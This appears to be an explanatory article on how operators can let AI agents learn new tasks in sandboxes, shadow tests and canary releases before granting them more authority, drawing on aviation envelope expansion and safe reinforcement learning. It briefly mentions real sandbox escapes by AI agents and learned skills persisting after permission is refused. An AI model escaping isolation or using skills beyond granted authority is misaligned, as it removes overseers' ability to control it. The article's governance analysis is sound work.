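# Safe exploration beyond a validated envelope: sandboxes, shadow tests and canary releases before an AI system gets more authority

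## What a validated envelope is, and how it differs from capability and authority

An AI system that acts in a hospital, on a road or in a computer operations centre usually works under limits on what it may do. Its operator tends to permit the tasks it has already performed acceptably and withhold the others. Safe exploration beyond a validated envelope means letting the system learn some of the withheld tasks in a place where its mistakes do no harm, checking what it has learned, and only then deciding whether it may do them for real. Most of the methods are older than current AI, and the word "envelope" comes from aviation.

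### The flight envelope

To an aircraft designer, a flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads that a design can sustain. During a test programme, the term means only the part of that range that test pilots have already flown successfully. A speed nobody has tried is outside this envelope, even if the aircraft is able to fly at it. Test crews call gradually extending the envelope "envelope expansion", and some learning algorithms now enlarge a known safe region in much the same way.

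NASA carried out a long expansion of this kind with a rebuilt F-18 fighter, the High Alpha Research Vehicle (HARV). Alpha is the angle of attack, the angle between the direction an aircraft's body and wings point and the direction it is travelling. When the angle grows large, the air separates from the wings, lift falls, drag rises and the aircraft may stall. According to NASA's *F-18 High Angle-of-Attack (Alpha) Research Vehicle* (2003), pilots made 101 research flights between 1987 and 1989, at angles up to 55 degrees, with no external change to the aircraft. Engineers then mounted three movable vanes around each engine's exhaust, so that pilots could steer by deflecting the jet at angles where rudders and other control surfaces lose their effect. Flights with the new system began in July 1991, and by February 1992 the pilots had shown stable flight at about 70 degrees.

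*The F-18 High Alpha Research Vehicle* (Regenie, Gatlin and colleagues, 1992) describes the extensive work that came before those seven months. Engineers ran new control software first in a workstation simulation, then in a real-time simulator built entirely in software, and then in one with the real flight computers in the loop. The final check was on the "iron bird", an F-18 that could not fly but had working hydraulics and control surfaces. On the ground, the engineers turned engine exhaust onto the vanes to measure heat and strain. In the air, pilots flew fast yawing manoeuvres early on to show that the aircraft could recover without the vanes. The whole expansion took 38 flights and a little over seven hours of vectored flying.

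The HARV also had safeguards in case an experiment went wrong. It had a parachute for spins the pilot could not otherwise recover from, and the original F-18 control system stayed aboard as a backup and for take-offs and landings. The research computer sent its commands to the original computer, which controlled every input and output. Regenie and colleagues explain that this arrangement let the engineers class the experimental software as not critical to flight safety, test it less heavily and change a constant within a day. The engineers had issued six versions of the software by March 1992.

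Test crews still treat expanding the envelope as high-risk work. Hashii and Thompson, in *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, report that at the US Air Force and NASA, engineers in a control room watch live measurements to keep the aircraft within its safety limits or to predict its behaviour at the next test point. They also recommend planned "stop and consider" points for reviewing lessons, for example after an aircraft has carried 80 per cent of its design load and before going to 100.

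A validated envelope is a set of combinations, each a task together with its conditions, so a single figure such as 70 degrees does not fully describe it. The HARV flew steadily at 70 degrees, but the complete rolls in the same programme went only to 65, and pilots had trouble holding the angle when they manoeuvred sideways at 65 or 70. Without the vanes, the aircraft flew steadily only to slightly above 30 degrees and was barely stable in a small range near 50, so reaching 55 degrees in the first phase did not show that it flew well there. Every test up to February 1992 used fixed throttles, so moving the throttle at 70 degrees was still outside the HARV's envelope, even if the aircraft could have handled it.

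### Envelope, capability and authority

The test pilot's sense of "envelope" carries over to AI with little change. A *validated envelope* is the set of tasks and conditions in which stated evidence shows that a system performs acceptably. The evidence has to be stated so that other people can inspect and dispute it, and somebody has to set the standard for acceptable performance. An *out-of-envelope task* is a task or condition for which the required evidence does not yet exist. The system may handle it well or dangerously, and nobody yet knows which.

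*Capability* is what a system can do, and *authority* is what it is permitted to do with real effect. Recent work on AI agents (programs, often built on a language model, that use tools to take actions) repeatedly makes this distinction. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, treats capability as a property of the machine and permission as a relation between the machine and its setting. A robot that works unsupervised in a warehouse does not automatically have permission to do so in a care home, even though its abilities are the same in both. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes one example agent handling the same user request at five levels of independence. The agent's capability stays constant, which makes its independence a design decision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework developed inside a large enterprise, rates the two on separate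 five-level scales. The capability rating informs the permitted level of autonomy but does not determine it.

Evidence is a third thing, distinct from both, and any of the three can run ahead of the others.

The easiest cases to find are those where capability exceeds authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can build a valid request to a stockbroker but has no permission to place the order. Authority can also exceed capability. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines authority as institutional and mentions a police officer's power to make arrests. An officer who can't catch a faster suspect still has the authority to arrest them.

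In July 1991, the HARV's capability exceeded its validated envelope. The vanes that would hold the aircraft at 70 degrees were already in place, but the demonstration was seven months away. An envelope can exceed capability only in the records. If the vanes had jammed a year later, the flight records would still have shown 70 degrees, but the aircraft could have held little more than 30. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding how a company may deploy AI agents, addresses this with a rule that earlier evidence counts only where the conditions it was gathered under still hold.

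An envelope is often deliberately wider than the authority granted. Kitplanes' *The Envelope, Please*, advice for people who fly aircraft they built themselves, recommends testing beyond the limits they plan to stay within when carrying passengers. Authority wider than the envelope is the worrying combination, and it can arise without any reckless decision. If the operator of a driverless car replaces its cameras, the unchanged permit still covers the same roads, but all the evidence came from the old cameras.

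### The operational design domain

Engineers describe the limits of an automated driving system by its *operational design domain*, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they design it to operate in. The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, finds that definition too loose for safety work and redefines the term using sets.

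The construction begins with a list of attributes of the world, such as road type, the presence of pedestrians and speed. Each attribute has a range of possible values, and the *operational domain* is every combination of those values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The operational design domain is a subset of the operational domain. Engineers define it with a finite list of statements. Shakeri's example has three: the road is a motorway, there are no pedestrians, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h on an empty motorway is inside the domain, but leaves it if a pedestrian walks onto the road. Software can monitor the statements, and if one fails, the system can ask the human driver to take over or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre" itself.

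This is close to a validated envelope, but Shakeri's definition covers the conditions in which engineers *designed* the system to operate safely, and designing for a condition doesn't show that the system is safe in it. A car's design domain may include rain even if all its test miles were driven in sunshine. The worked example adds that the system is "only allowed" to operate in the stated conditions, so it combines authority with design. Shakeri also points out that the domain belongs to a particular vehicle system and changes whenever its sensors or design change, so the new cameras above would matter even if they were better than the old ones.

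### A formal envelope for software agents

For an agent that works through text and software tools, the conditions that count are less often physical. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, start from requests that leave much unsaid, such as a message asking an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. They propose four predicates, tests that a possible action either passes or fails:

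- σ, the semantic predicate: the action is what the person asked for (the right traveller, arriving before the meeting).
- ε, the evidentiary predicate: it rests on admissible sources (the current travel policy, fares less than 15 minutes old).
- π, the procedural predicate: it follows a permitted method (check the policy first, keep a way to release any held fare).
- ι, the institutional predicate: it falls within the agent's role (domestic travel, same cabin, a fare increase below a cap).

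If A is the set of actions open to the agent, the *delegation envelope* D is the set of those that pass all four:

D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

Inside the envelope, the agent acts on its own. For example, it may hold a fare and draft a notice to the traveller. At the boundary, it asks before acting, for instance when a fare increase is close to the cap. Outside the envelope, it abstains or escalates to someone with the authority. It must not buy the ticket or change an international itinerary without approval.

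Taken literally, the formula leaves no room for the middle response, since an action is either in the set or not. Somebody has to choose a margin around the edge within which the agent asks. Armesto and Kolb's second version makes such a choice easier to express, because it allows for doubt about whether the predicates hold:

Pr[ σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) ] ≥ α(R(a))

Here R(a) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. Confidence of 95 per cent might be enough to reformat a document but far too little to sign a contract.

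Checking actions one at a time is also not enough. An institution may let a person draft payments and approve payments, but not do both in the same workflow, so Armesto and Kolb add a condition on the whole sequence. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) has a similar envelope, in which every step of a run must satisfy the agent's permissions, its domain, a set of invariants and the applicable rules. This check would catch the payment problem only if it took the earlier steps into account.

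*Toward a Science of Intent* is a conceptual paper without experiments, and both its authors are executives of a company that develops two of the systems it uses as examples. That matters little for a definition. A more serious limit here is that a delegation envelope describes authority, not validation. The evidentiary predicate concerns the documents behind a decision and ignores the agent's record of making such decisions. An institution could define all four predicates for an agent that nobody had ever tried. Joining the two ideas would require a fifth predicate, true only when the required evidence exists for this version of the agent, this kind of action and these conditions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* goes some way towards this by requiring more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each higher level of autonomy. It presents the requirement as an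 engineering rule and does not claim to have proved it.

### An operations agent

A hypothetical company runs an online shop on 400 servers. A software agent watches their health reports and may restart unresponsive servers without asking anybody, one at a time and at most ten an hour. A long log of successful restarts supports this permission. The company now wants the agent to change the servers' configuration as well, including settings such as how many customers one machine serves at once. The agent can already write a plausible configuration file, so changing configuration is within its capability to some unknown degree, but it is outside both its validated envelope and its authority.

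A restart affects one machine and its result is visible within minutes, whereas a configuration change persists, can spread to all 400 machines, and may do no damage until the next busy evening. Restoring the earlier settings, a *rollback*, does not recover the orders that customers failed to place in the meantime. If new settings take effect only when a server restarts, an agent permitted both to save draft settings and to restart servers could also put a change live without being authorised to do so.

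The company can expand the agent's authority in one respect without expanding it in others. Cuneo and colleagues specify authority by listing permitted actions; the accounts, data and tools in scope; operating limits; the length of the mandate; required approvals; and the conditions for escalation and revocation. The operations agent might start with restarts, then also be allowed to change one harmless setting, and later others. Its permission might cover a single rack or the whole fleet, allow two changes a day or fifty, and last for one maintenance night or until revoked. An engineer might approve every change, or only the large ones.

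*AI-GRACE* reduces the question of approval to five levels, from an agent that only retrieves information to one that coordinates broad tasks under supervision. At level 2, a human approves each consequential action. At level 3, the agent carries out a defined class of actions without individual approval. Each type of action has its own level, so this agent could be at level 3 for restarts and level 2 for configuration. Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a fictional bank and acknowledge that nobody has validated it empirically.

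Once the agent has learned the new task, the company freezes a version of it, called the *candidate*, and submits it for approval. The *incumbent* is whatever does the job now, here the engineers who change settings by hand. The route to wider authority has five stages, with a *promotion gate* before each move to the next. Each gate consists of the evidence the company requires and a named person who decides. If the sandbox is isolated, the canary release is the first stage at which a wrong setting can reach a customer.

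| Stage | What the operations agent does | Does it see live cases? | Do its actions have real effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Practises configuration changes on copies of the servers, cut off from the real ones | No | No |
| Verification | Works, as a frozen candidate, through test problems that it did not meet in training | No | No |
| Shadow test | Receives today's real faults and proposes changes, which go into a log and no further | Yes | No |
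| Canary release | Changes settings on, say, 4 of the 400 servers, under stopping conditions that the engineers set beforehand | Yes, a small share | Yes, on that share only |
| Wider authority | Makes the approved kinds of change across the agreed part of the fleet | Yes | Yes, within the new limits |

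## The argument for learning a task before being permitted to do it

On the route from sandbox to wider authority, the operations agent practises configuration changes before anybody has decided whether it may make them. A cautious company could reverse the order and forbid the agent even to practise until someone has agreed that it should have the task. The case for learning first rests on five premises:

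1. Useful tasks lie outside the validated envelope, and demand will push systems towards them.
2. People find out whether a system can do such a task safely largely by letting it try.
3. Trying costs less where actions have no outside effect.
4. What people observe there predicts the system's behaviour under real authority well enough.
5. Someone other than the learner decides whether to expand its authority, and can reverse the decision.

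If these five premises are true, an operator should let a system learn out-of-envelope tasks in a sandbox and treat permission as a separate, later decision. The conclusion depends on all five. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim about deployment is only as strong as the weakest evidence it depends on. By that rule, excellent isolation can't make up for a sandbox that resembles no real workplace.

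The third premise is nearly true by definition if the isolation holds. It did not hold in the recent escapes of OpenAI and Anthropic agents that Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* discusses. The fourth is an empirical question whose answer varies by task. Singh and colleagues say that simulators allow cheap, repeatable exploration but cannot establish real-world validity without further evidence that their results transfer.

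The fifth is organisational. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lets whatever generates changes to an agent explore freely, but gives it no control over the audit that decides whether a change stays. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that modify themselves from experience. Local success is evidence that a change is useful, but it does not authorise using the change more widely.

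### Demand, and leaving the task to people

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* traces the pressure to give AI agents wider authority to the economics of software that performs a whole service instead of helping an employee perform it. Some users adopt such agents very quickly. According to *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), the open-source agent OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its registry grew to more than 5,400 community-written skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry.

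However, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, report that doubts about the reliability and security of agents have become a barrier to adoption. Both observations can be true if enthusiasts adopt first and organisations that must answer for failures hold back. The first premise therefore seems sound as a prediction about overall demand, but weaker as a prediction about any particular hospital or company.

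Demand for a task also does not mean that a machine should do it. A company should often leave the task with the people who do it now, when it is rare, when they already do it well, or when one bad failure would outweigh years of savings. If the online shop's engineers change a certain payment setting only twice a year, the savings from using an agent would probably never cover the cost of teaching and testing it. It would also take decades to collect enough cases to judge the agent's work.

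Reserving a task for people requires some enforcement. Otherwise, engineers with a long queue may approve a capable agent's changes without reading them, which would give the agent authority that nobody decided to grant.

### Finding out by trying, and two alternatives

If engineers could prove in advance that the agent would handle a new task safely, they would not need to let it try. They can prove this for some controllers whose equations they wrote themselves. Singh and colleagues observe that large learned models are harder to verify because many verification methods assume an analytically specified controller.

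Proof remains useful for narrow limits enforced outside the learned part of the system. The online shop could guarantee that every configuration file is well formed, that the agent never touches more than four servers in an hour, and that the number of customers per machine stays between 50 and 500. It could not prove that 300 is a good number for next Friday evening, because that depends on what the customers do. Lonkar gives similar examples, including lists of permitted tools, network restrictions, resource limits and required approvals. Lonkar also makes these checks mandatory, so a high score on the task cannot make up for failing one. Proof is the better method where engineers can state a limit exactly and cannot tolerate a breach, and it leaves them less to learn from trials.

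The other alternative is to learn on the job, with a person ready to step in. Companies developing automated vehicles do a good deal of this. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that vehicles with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025. The companies had to report each time a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another concern. Some of the permits allow testing with nobody at the wheel, so not all of this learning was supervised. The total also excludes simulation and private tracks, so it covers only part of the learning.

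California now requires manufacturers to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply for commercial deployment, according to a Sierra Daily News report on the state's April 2026 rules. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. Manufacturers must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

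Supervision works well when mistakes develop slowly enough for the supervisor to notice and correct them. A safety driver can often brake in time, but an engineer who approves a configuration change has no comparable remedy if the servers fail days later. Supervised practice also exposes other people to the learner's errors, including road users who never agreed to take part. Its main advantage is that it takes place in the real setting, which matters most when nobody knows how to build a good imitation.

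In *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, Pisano (1994) compared how much firms emphasized laboratory experiments, which he called "learning-before-doing", with how long development took in 23 projects to develop drug manufacturing processes. In chemical-based production, where theoretical and practical knowledge was deep, more laboratory work was associated with faster development. In biotechnology, where people often described the process as more of an art than a science, it did not seem to save time. Pisano's explanation was that a laboratory can stand in for a factory only to the extent that people know which features of the factory matter. He measured speed, not safety, and 23 projects is a small sample, but the explanation still seems relevant.

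If the same holds for AI systems, the case for a sandbox is strongest for tasks that people understand moderately well. People who understand a task completely may be able to derive the answer without a trial. If they understand it poorly, they cannot build a sandbox worth learning in, and it is better to supervise the system on real cases or leave the task to people. Changing server settings is partly a task of the moderately understood kind. The company can copy its servers almost exactly, because they are mostly software, but it cannot reproduce how customers use them on a Friday evening. The agent could learn in the sandbox to write valid settings and recover from bad ones, and an engineer could supervise it while it learns how real traffic responds.

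A weaker version of the second premise therefore holds. A learned system usually needs some trials, but a proof can settle some of the questions, and some of the trials have to take place in the real world.

### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how good a sandbox has to be. Suppose the agent would make 200 configuration changes on live servers, that 5 per cent of them would fail, and that each failure would cost 100. The expected loss is

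200 × 0.05 × 100 = 1,000

Learning first in a sandbox costs 200 and removes a share c of the failures. The expected total is 200 + 1,000(1 − c), which is below 1,000 whenever c exceeds 20 per cent. Even a fairly crude sandbox might meet that standard.

The result changes if a pass makes the operator bolder. Suppose that the company responds to a pass by permitting five times as many changes, and that the failure rate per change stays the same as before the expansion. The sandbox now pays only if

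200 + 5 × 1,000(1 − c) < 1,000

so c must exceed 84 per cent. A sandbox that prevented 80 per cent of failures would be a considerable achievement, and the company would still lose 1,200 instead of 1,000. More generally, if a pass multiplies the number of tasks by k, the threshold is 1 − 0.8/k. Doubling the work requires c above 60 per cent, and a tenfold increase requires more than 92.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* calls the same mechanism "risk compensation", meaning that people take more risk once an activity becomes safer. The app implements a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues in which companies compete to build AI. When a safety breakthrough makes systems of a given performance safer, the companies respond by building riskier ones, and competition can cancel the entire safety gain. Companies that already operate at the highest performance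 they can afford keep the gain, because they can't raise performance any further. The equivalent in the server example is an agent that already makes every change there is to make, so k stays at 1.

This is a model, not a set of observations, and it gives only limited support to the fivefold case. Modeling Cooperation says that people who use seat belts and cycle helmets usually cancel only part of the safety benefit by taking more risks. It also considers a safety improvement highly unlikely to raise total risk in practice. In the example, total risk rises at any c below 80 per cent, even without counting the cost of the sandbox.

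The calculation's largest omission is the benefit of the 800 extra changes. If every change is worth b to the company, the threshold in the fivefold case falls to 0.84 − 0.16b. With b at 1, a hundredth of the loss from a failure, c has to exceed 68 per cent, and with b at 3 only 36 per cent. An operator may reasonably accept more failures in total in exchange for much more useful work. But if the company collects the benefit while its customers bear part of the loss, the company's threshold will be too low for them.

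Comparing the sandbox with untrained live trials also makes it look better than it is, because the company has engineers who can do the job. If the engineers fail on 2 per cent of changes, their failures cost 400 over 200 changes, and the sandbox costs less only if c exceeds 80 per cent. If they fail on 1 per cent, even a perfect sandbox only matches them, because both cost 200. These figures ignore wages, and the sandbox's fixed cost of 200 would hardly matter over several thousand changes.

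Several other simplifications could matter more than the exact threshold. The extra tasks may be harder than the original ones, so the agent may fail more often. One failure could cost 10,000 instead of 100. The agent would learn something from 200 live trials, so its failure rate without a sandbox might not stay at 5 per cent. The company also has to estimate c before it has any live results.

### A skill remains after permission is refused

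The calculation leaves out a drawback of learning first. Even if the company refuses permission at the end, the agent has already learned the task.

Withdrawing a skill from an agent that modifies itself may take more than deleting a file. Chen and colleagues, who coded 683 papers for their survey, point out that a stored memory, skill or workflow rule can lie unused and then influence the agent again when it is retrieved or reloaded. They found plenty of research on controlling what enters an agent's memory, but little evidence on repairing everything that later derives from an unsafe item. A skill can also move into the model itself. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a system called Harness-Zero, which takes behaviour produced by a specialised harness, the software surrounding a model, and trains it into the model's parameters, where it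 remains after the harness is removed.

This objection has a good answer for most tasks. An agent that knows how to change a server setting still can't do it without credentials, as long as the restriction sits outside the agent. The company can also teach the task to a copy while the current agent stays in service. If it decides not to deploy the copy, it can delete it along with its memory and stored skills. It must then avoid training later versions on the copy's logs, or some of the skill may come back. Even if some does, the ability to adjust server settings is a small worry.

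The reply is much weaker for a *dual-use* skill, one with both harmful and useful purposes. An agent that learns to find weaknesses in the company's servers so that engineers can repair them can find the same weaknesses for an intruder. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI capabilities raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. The company's permissions restrict the agent only on the company's own systems, so they offer no protection if somebody steals a copy. The company also cannot count on erasing the skill. Bengio and colleagues still list the durable removal of dangerous knowledge from openly released models as a research priority, and they describe the spread of risk after a release as irreversible.

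To include this danger in the break-even calculation, let R be the expected loss from misuse of the skill, which applies whether or not the system passes the gate. If the work doesn't expand, the sandbox is worth using only if c exceeds (200 + R)/1,000. Once R reaches 800, no sandbox is good enough, because c would have to exceed 1.

For dual-use skills, then, somebody has to decide before the sandbox stage whether the system should learn the task. This puts permission before learning, so the argument for learning first should not apply to these skills. It can still apply to tasks where almost all the danger comes from acting on live systems.

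### When every path ends in expansion

The other serious objection is that reviewers may be very unlikely to reject a candidate late in the process, even if the rules allow it. By the time it has passed the sandbox, the tests and the shadow stage, the company has spent money on it and colleagues are expecting it.

Product development offers some evidence, because many companies have long used staged reviews to decide which projects to continue. Robert Cooper, who developed a widely used version called Stage-Gate, writes that projects acquire "a life of their own" through sunk costs, company politics and enthusiasm. Reviewers seldom stop a project, and in many of the firms he investigated nobody had ever intended to stop one once it was under way.

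Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, surveyed 211 businesses and found that in about half of them gate meetings did not produce decisions. Of the best-performing businesses, 85 per cent had written criteria for continuing or stopping, compared with a quarter of the worst. However, the businesses rated their own performance, the correlation does not show that written criteria caused the success, and both researchers work for the company that owns the Stage-Gate trademark. Their gates also decide on investments, not safety. Reviewers might take a safety gate more seriously, or they might approve candidates more readily, since a bad product soon shows up in the sales figures, while authority granted too early may do no visible harm for months.

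Competition probably adds to the pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a race, and tested whether their choices depended on the level of risk, their own appetite for risk or their position in the race. Falling behind drove unsafe choices. An idealised race differs greatly from a hospital's approval committee, but a manager who hears that a rival's agent already changes its own settings faces a similar pressure.

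A gate can, however, err towards rejection. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a gate used 48 validation tasks in each context to decide whether a modified agent should replace the current one. The researchers then tested all the valid candidates, including those the gate had rejected, on 56 separate audit tasks. Across three ways of generating candidates, the gate adopted only two candidates, although a substantial fraction met the target on the audit tasks. Further runs supported the improvement of at least one candidate that the gate had rejected for lack of evidence. But this gate applied a statistical rule, so we can infer little from it about a committee whose members have promised their superiors a launch.

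California's autonomous vehicle permits give a rough picture of a staged path. In February 2021, CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles California* (2021) listed 55 companies with permits to test with a safety driver and six with permits to test without one. Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024* later listed 31 with a driver and six without, and three companies authorised to operate commercially. Most companies had not reached the last stage. The counts do not show why, and some companies may have run out of money or interest without being refused a permit.

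An operator can make refusal more likely by fixing the criteria before it sees the results. Lonkar, an independent researcher, requires a candidate to beat the incumbent by a set margin on at least one main objective, lose no more than a set amount on any protected ability, and pass every mandatory check. Lonkar has not tried the scheme on a real agent, but its margins would at least make a lowered standard visible. Cooper recommends "red flags", conditions that oblige a project leader to call for a review without waiting for the next gate. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* would let authority shrink as well as grow, so no pass would grant it permanently.

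Forty passes in a row could mean that all forty candidates were good or that the gate stops nothing. The company can find out which by occasionally submitting a candidate with a known fault. It can also limit how much authority a single pass grants. If a pass can at most double the number of configuration changes, the sandbox in the example has to remove 60 per cent of failures instead of 84 per cent.

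## Exploring outward from a known safe region

Reinforcement learning researchers have worked out the conditions under which an agent can safely explore outward from a known safe region, but these conditions suit a rover on a hillside much better than an agent that writes configuration files. A company that widens an agent's authority only a little with each promotion might ask whether such exploration could replace a sandbox. The agent would start from settings it already handles safely, try slightly different ones on the live servers, and move outward as the results came in, much as test pilots extend a flight envelope.

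### Why ordinary trial and error fails

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a *reward*, a number that its designers attach to good results. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time. Finding the best actions requires *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results nobody knows yet.

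In a video game, exploration uses little more than computing time. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) point out in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that a classical agent accepts any short-term loss for a long-term gain, whereas a single unsafe action may break a robot or harm its surroundings. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) observe in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that a car exploring by steering at random would almost certainly crash. This makes random exploration unsafe even if the algorithm would eventually have produced a good driver.

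The problem is older than either paper. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite 2008 work by Hans and colleagues that used a backup policy already known to be safe, but say it is unclear how to find one. They also cite Moldovan and Abbeel, who in 2012 studied how an agent can explore without getting stuck where no safe action remains. That method needed an accurate probabilistic model of the system. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) for the view that safety in reinforcement learning was still largely an open problem.

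When an agent learns safety from penalties subtracted from its reward, it has to do something unsafe before a penalty can teach it anything. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, note that most existing methods guarantee safety only after training has converged, or only on average. Neither guarantee is enough when a single violation can cause damage.

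### How a safe set grows

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best input to an unknown function while trying only inputs that it can show to be safe. They tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting could hurt a patient. Later methods adapted its basic procedure to agents that move through a series of states.

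Let g(s) be a safety score for state s. The state is safe if g(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent does not know g, but it can measure the score, with some error, in any state it visits. Its designers start it with a *safe seed*, a set of states they already know to be safe.

From the measurements, a statistical model computes a range for the score in each state, with a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s). The early methods used a *Gaussian process*, a model that assumes nearby states have similar scores and gives wider ranges further from the data. The algorithm then certifies a new state s if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

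l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

Here d is the distance between the two states, and L, the *Lipschitz constant*, is the most the score can change per unit of distance. The formula assumes that the score at s′ is as low as the measurements allow and that it falls as steeply as L allows on the way to s. If the result is still above the threshold, s is safe.

Suppose the online shop's operations agent is choosing how many customers one server handles at once. The safety score is the share of the server's memory that stays free, and the company wants at least half of it free, so h = 0.5. At a load of 100 customers the lower bound is 0.8, and L is 0.02 per customer. The agent can certify any load for which

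0.8 − 0.02 × (load − 100) ≥ 0.5

which means loads up to 115. If measurements at 115 then give a lower bound of 0.7, the limit moves to 125. The steps get shorter as the score approaches the threshold. A lower bound of 0.52 would allow only one more customer.

The agent also has to choose where to measure next. An agent that only pursued reward might stay at a safe load and never learn whether a higher one was also safe. Murali and colleagues therefore define *expanders*, which are certified states from which a single action leads to an uncertified state that might be safe. If the range at load 100 runs from 0.8 to 0.9, the formula would allow loads up to 120 if the true score were at the top of that range. Load 116 might therefore be safe, which makes 115 an expander. The agent goes to the expander with the widest range, because measurements there should reduce the uncertainty most.

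The proof of safety works by induction. The seed is safe by assumption. Suppose that every state certified so far is safe and that every range contains the true score. Then, for a newly certified state s,

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

so s is safe too, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The argument can fail only if one of the ranges misses the true score. The designers choose a small number δ, and the mathematics keeps the probability of any such miss, in any state at any time, below δ. Murali and colleagues set δ at 0.05 in their experiments, so their guarantee held with a probability of at least 95 per cent over a whole run.

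### A way back

SafeOpt can try any certified input at any moment, but a rover has to drive from one place to the next. It could be safe on the flat floor of a crater but trapped there if the walls were too steep to climb. Turchetta and colleagues designed the SafeMDP algorithm so that the agent never enters a state with no safe way out, and demonstrated it with a rover on digital terrain maps.

Wachi and Sui write the requirement as two extra conditions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020). Let S be the states that pass the formula above, and let X be the safe set from the previous round. A state in S joins the new safe set only if the agent can reach it from X in one step and can return to X, possibly over many steps, without leaving S.

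Software changes can also leave a system working but be impossible to undo. The servers might run well after the agent converts their data to a new storage format, but if the old software can't read that format, there is no way back. The formula alone would allow the conversion, but the second condition would rule it out.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that SafeMDP explores all of the *safely reachable* part of its world, which can be much smaller than the safe part. If a strip of dangerous ground separates a rover from a safe plain, the rover will never visit the plain.

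For a moving machine, recovery also depends on its controls. Berkenkamp and colleagues studied a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The motor is weak, so the pendulum inevitably falls once it leans too far. The *region of attraction* of a policy is the set of states from which that policy always brings the system back to its target. To find it, they used a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If x is the state, π(x) the action the policy chooses and f the resulting movement, the test is

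v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

for every state other than the target where v is below some level c. Each step then takes the system "downhill", and it ends up at the target. Because the agent is still learning f, the algorithm applies the test to the highest value of v that its measurements leave plausible. When exploration takes the system to the edge of the verified region, the current policy takes over and brings it back.

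The agent started with a model in which the pendulum was too light and had no friction. After 50 measurements, the region it could certify as safe had grown but still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell. The algorithm is hard to scale because it runs its safety test at every point of a fine grid. A pendulum has two variables, its angle and speed, so a hundred values of each make 10,000 points, while a robot with six variables would need a trillion.

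### ActSafe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) is an attempt to extend the approach to robots that learn from camera images, where nobody can list the states in advance. Its algorithm certifies whole policies instead of individual states. It starts from an initial set of policies known to be safe and learns a model of how the world responds to the robot, including how uncertain the model is in each situation. It then considers only policies whose expected penalty for unsafe behavior stays within a limit even under the worst model that fits the data. From these it picks the policy expected to lead the robot to the situations where the model is most uncertain.

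This guarantee is weaker than the one for individual states because it limits only the expected total cost of an episode (one complete attempt at the task). If each collision costs 1 and the limit is 1, a policy can meet the limit by colliding once in every episode, or ten times in one episode out of ten. A designer who wants no collisions has to set the limit at zero.

In two simulated balancing tasks, with a Gaussian process as the model, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average model instead of the worst plausible one did incur safety costs, as did an exploration algorithm that ignored safety. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

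For the camera tasks, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. ActSafe violated the safety limits much less than the three algorithms they compared it with, but its reward was slightly lower than that of one of them. In a separate set of tasks with rare rewards, it broke the limit once.

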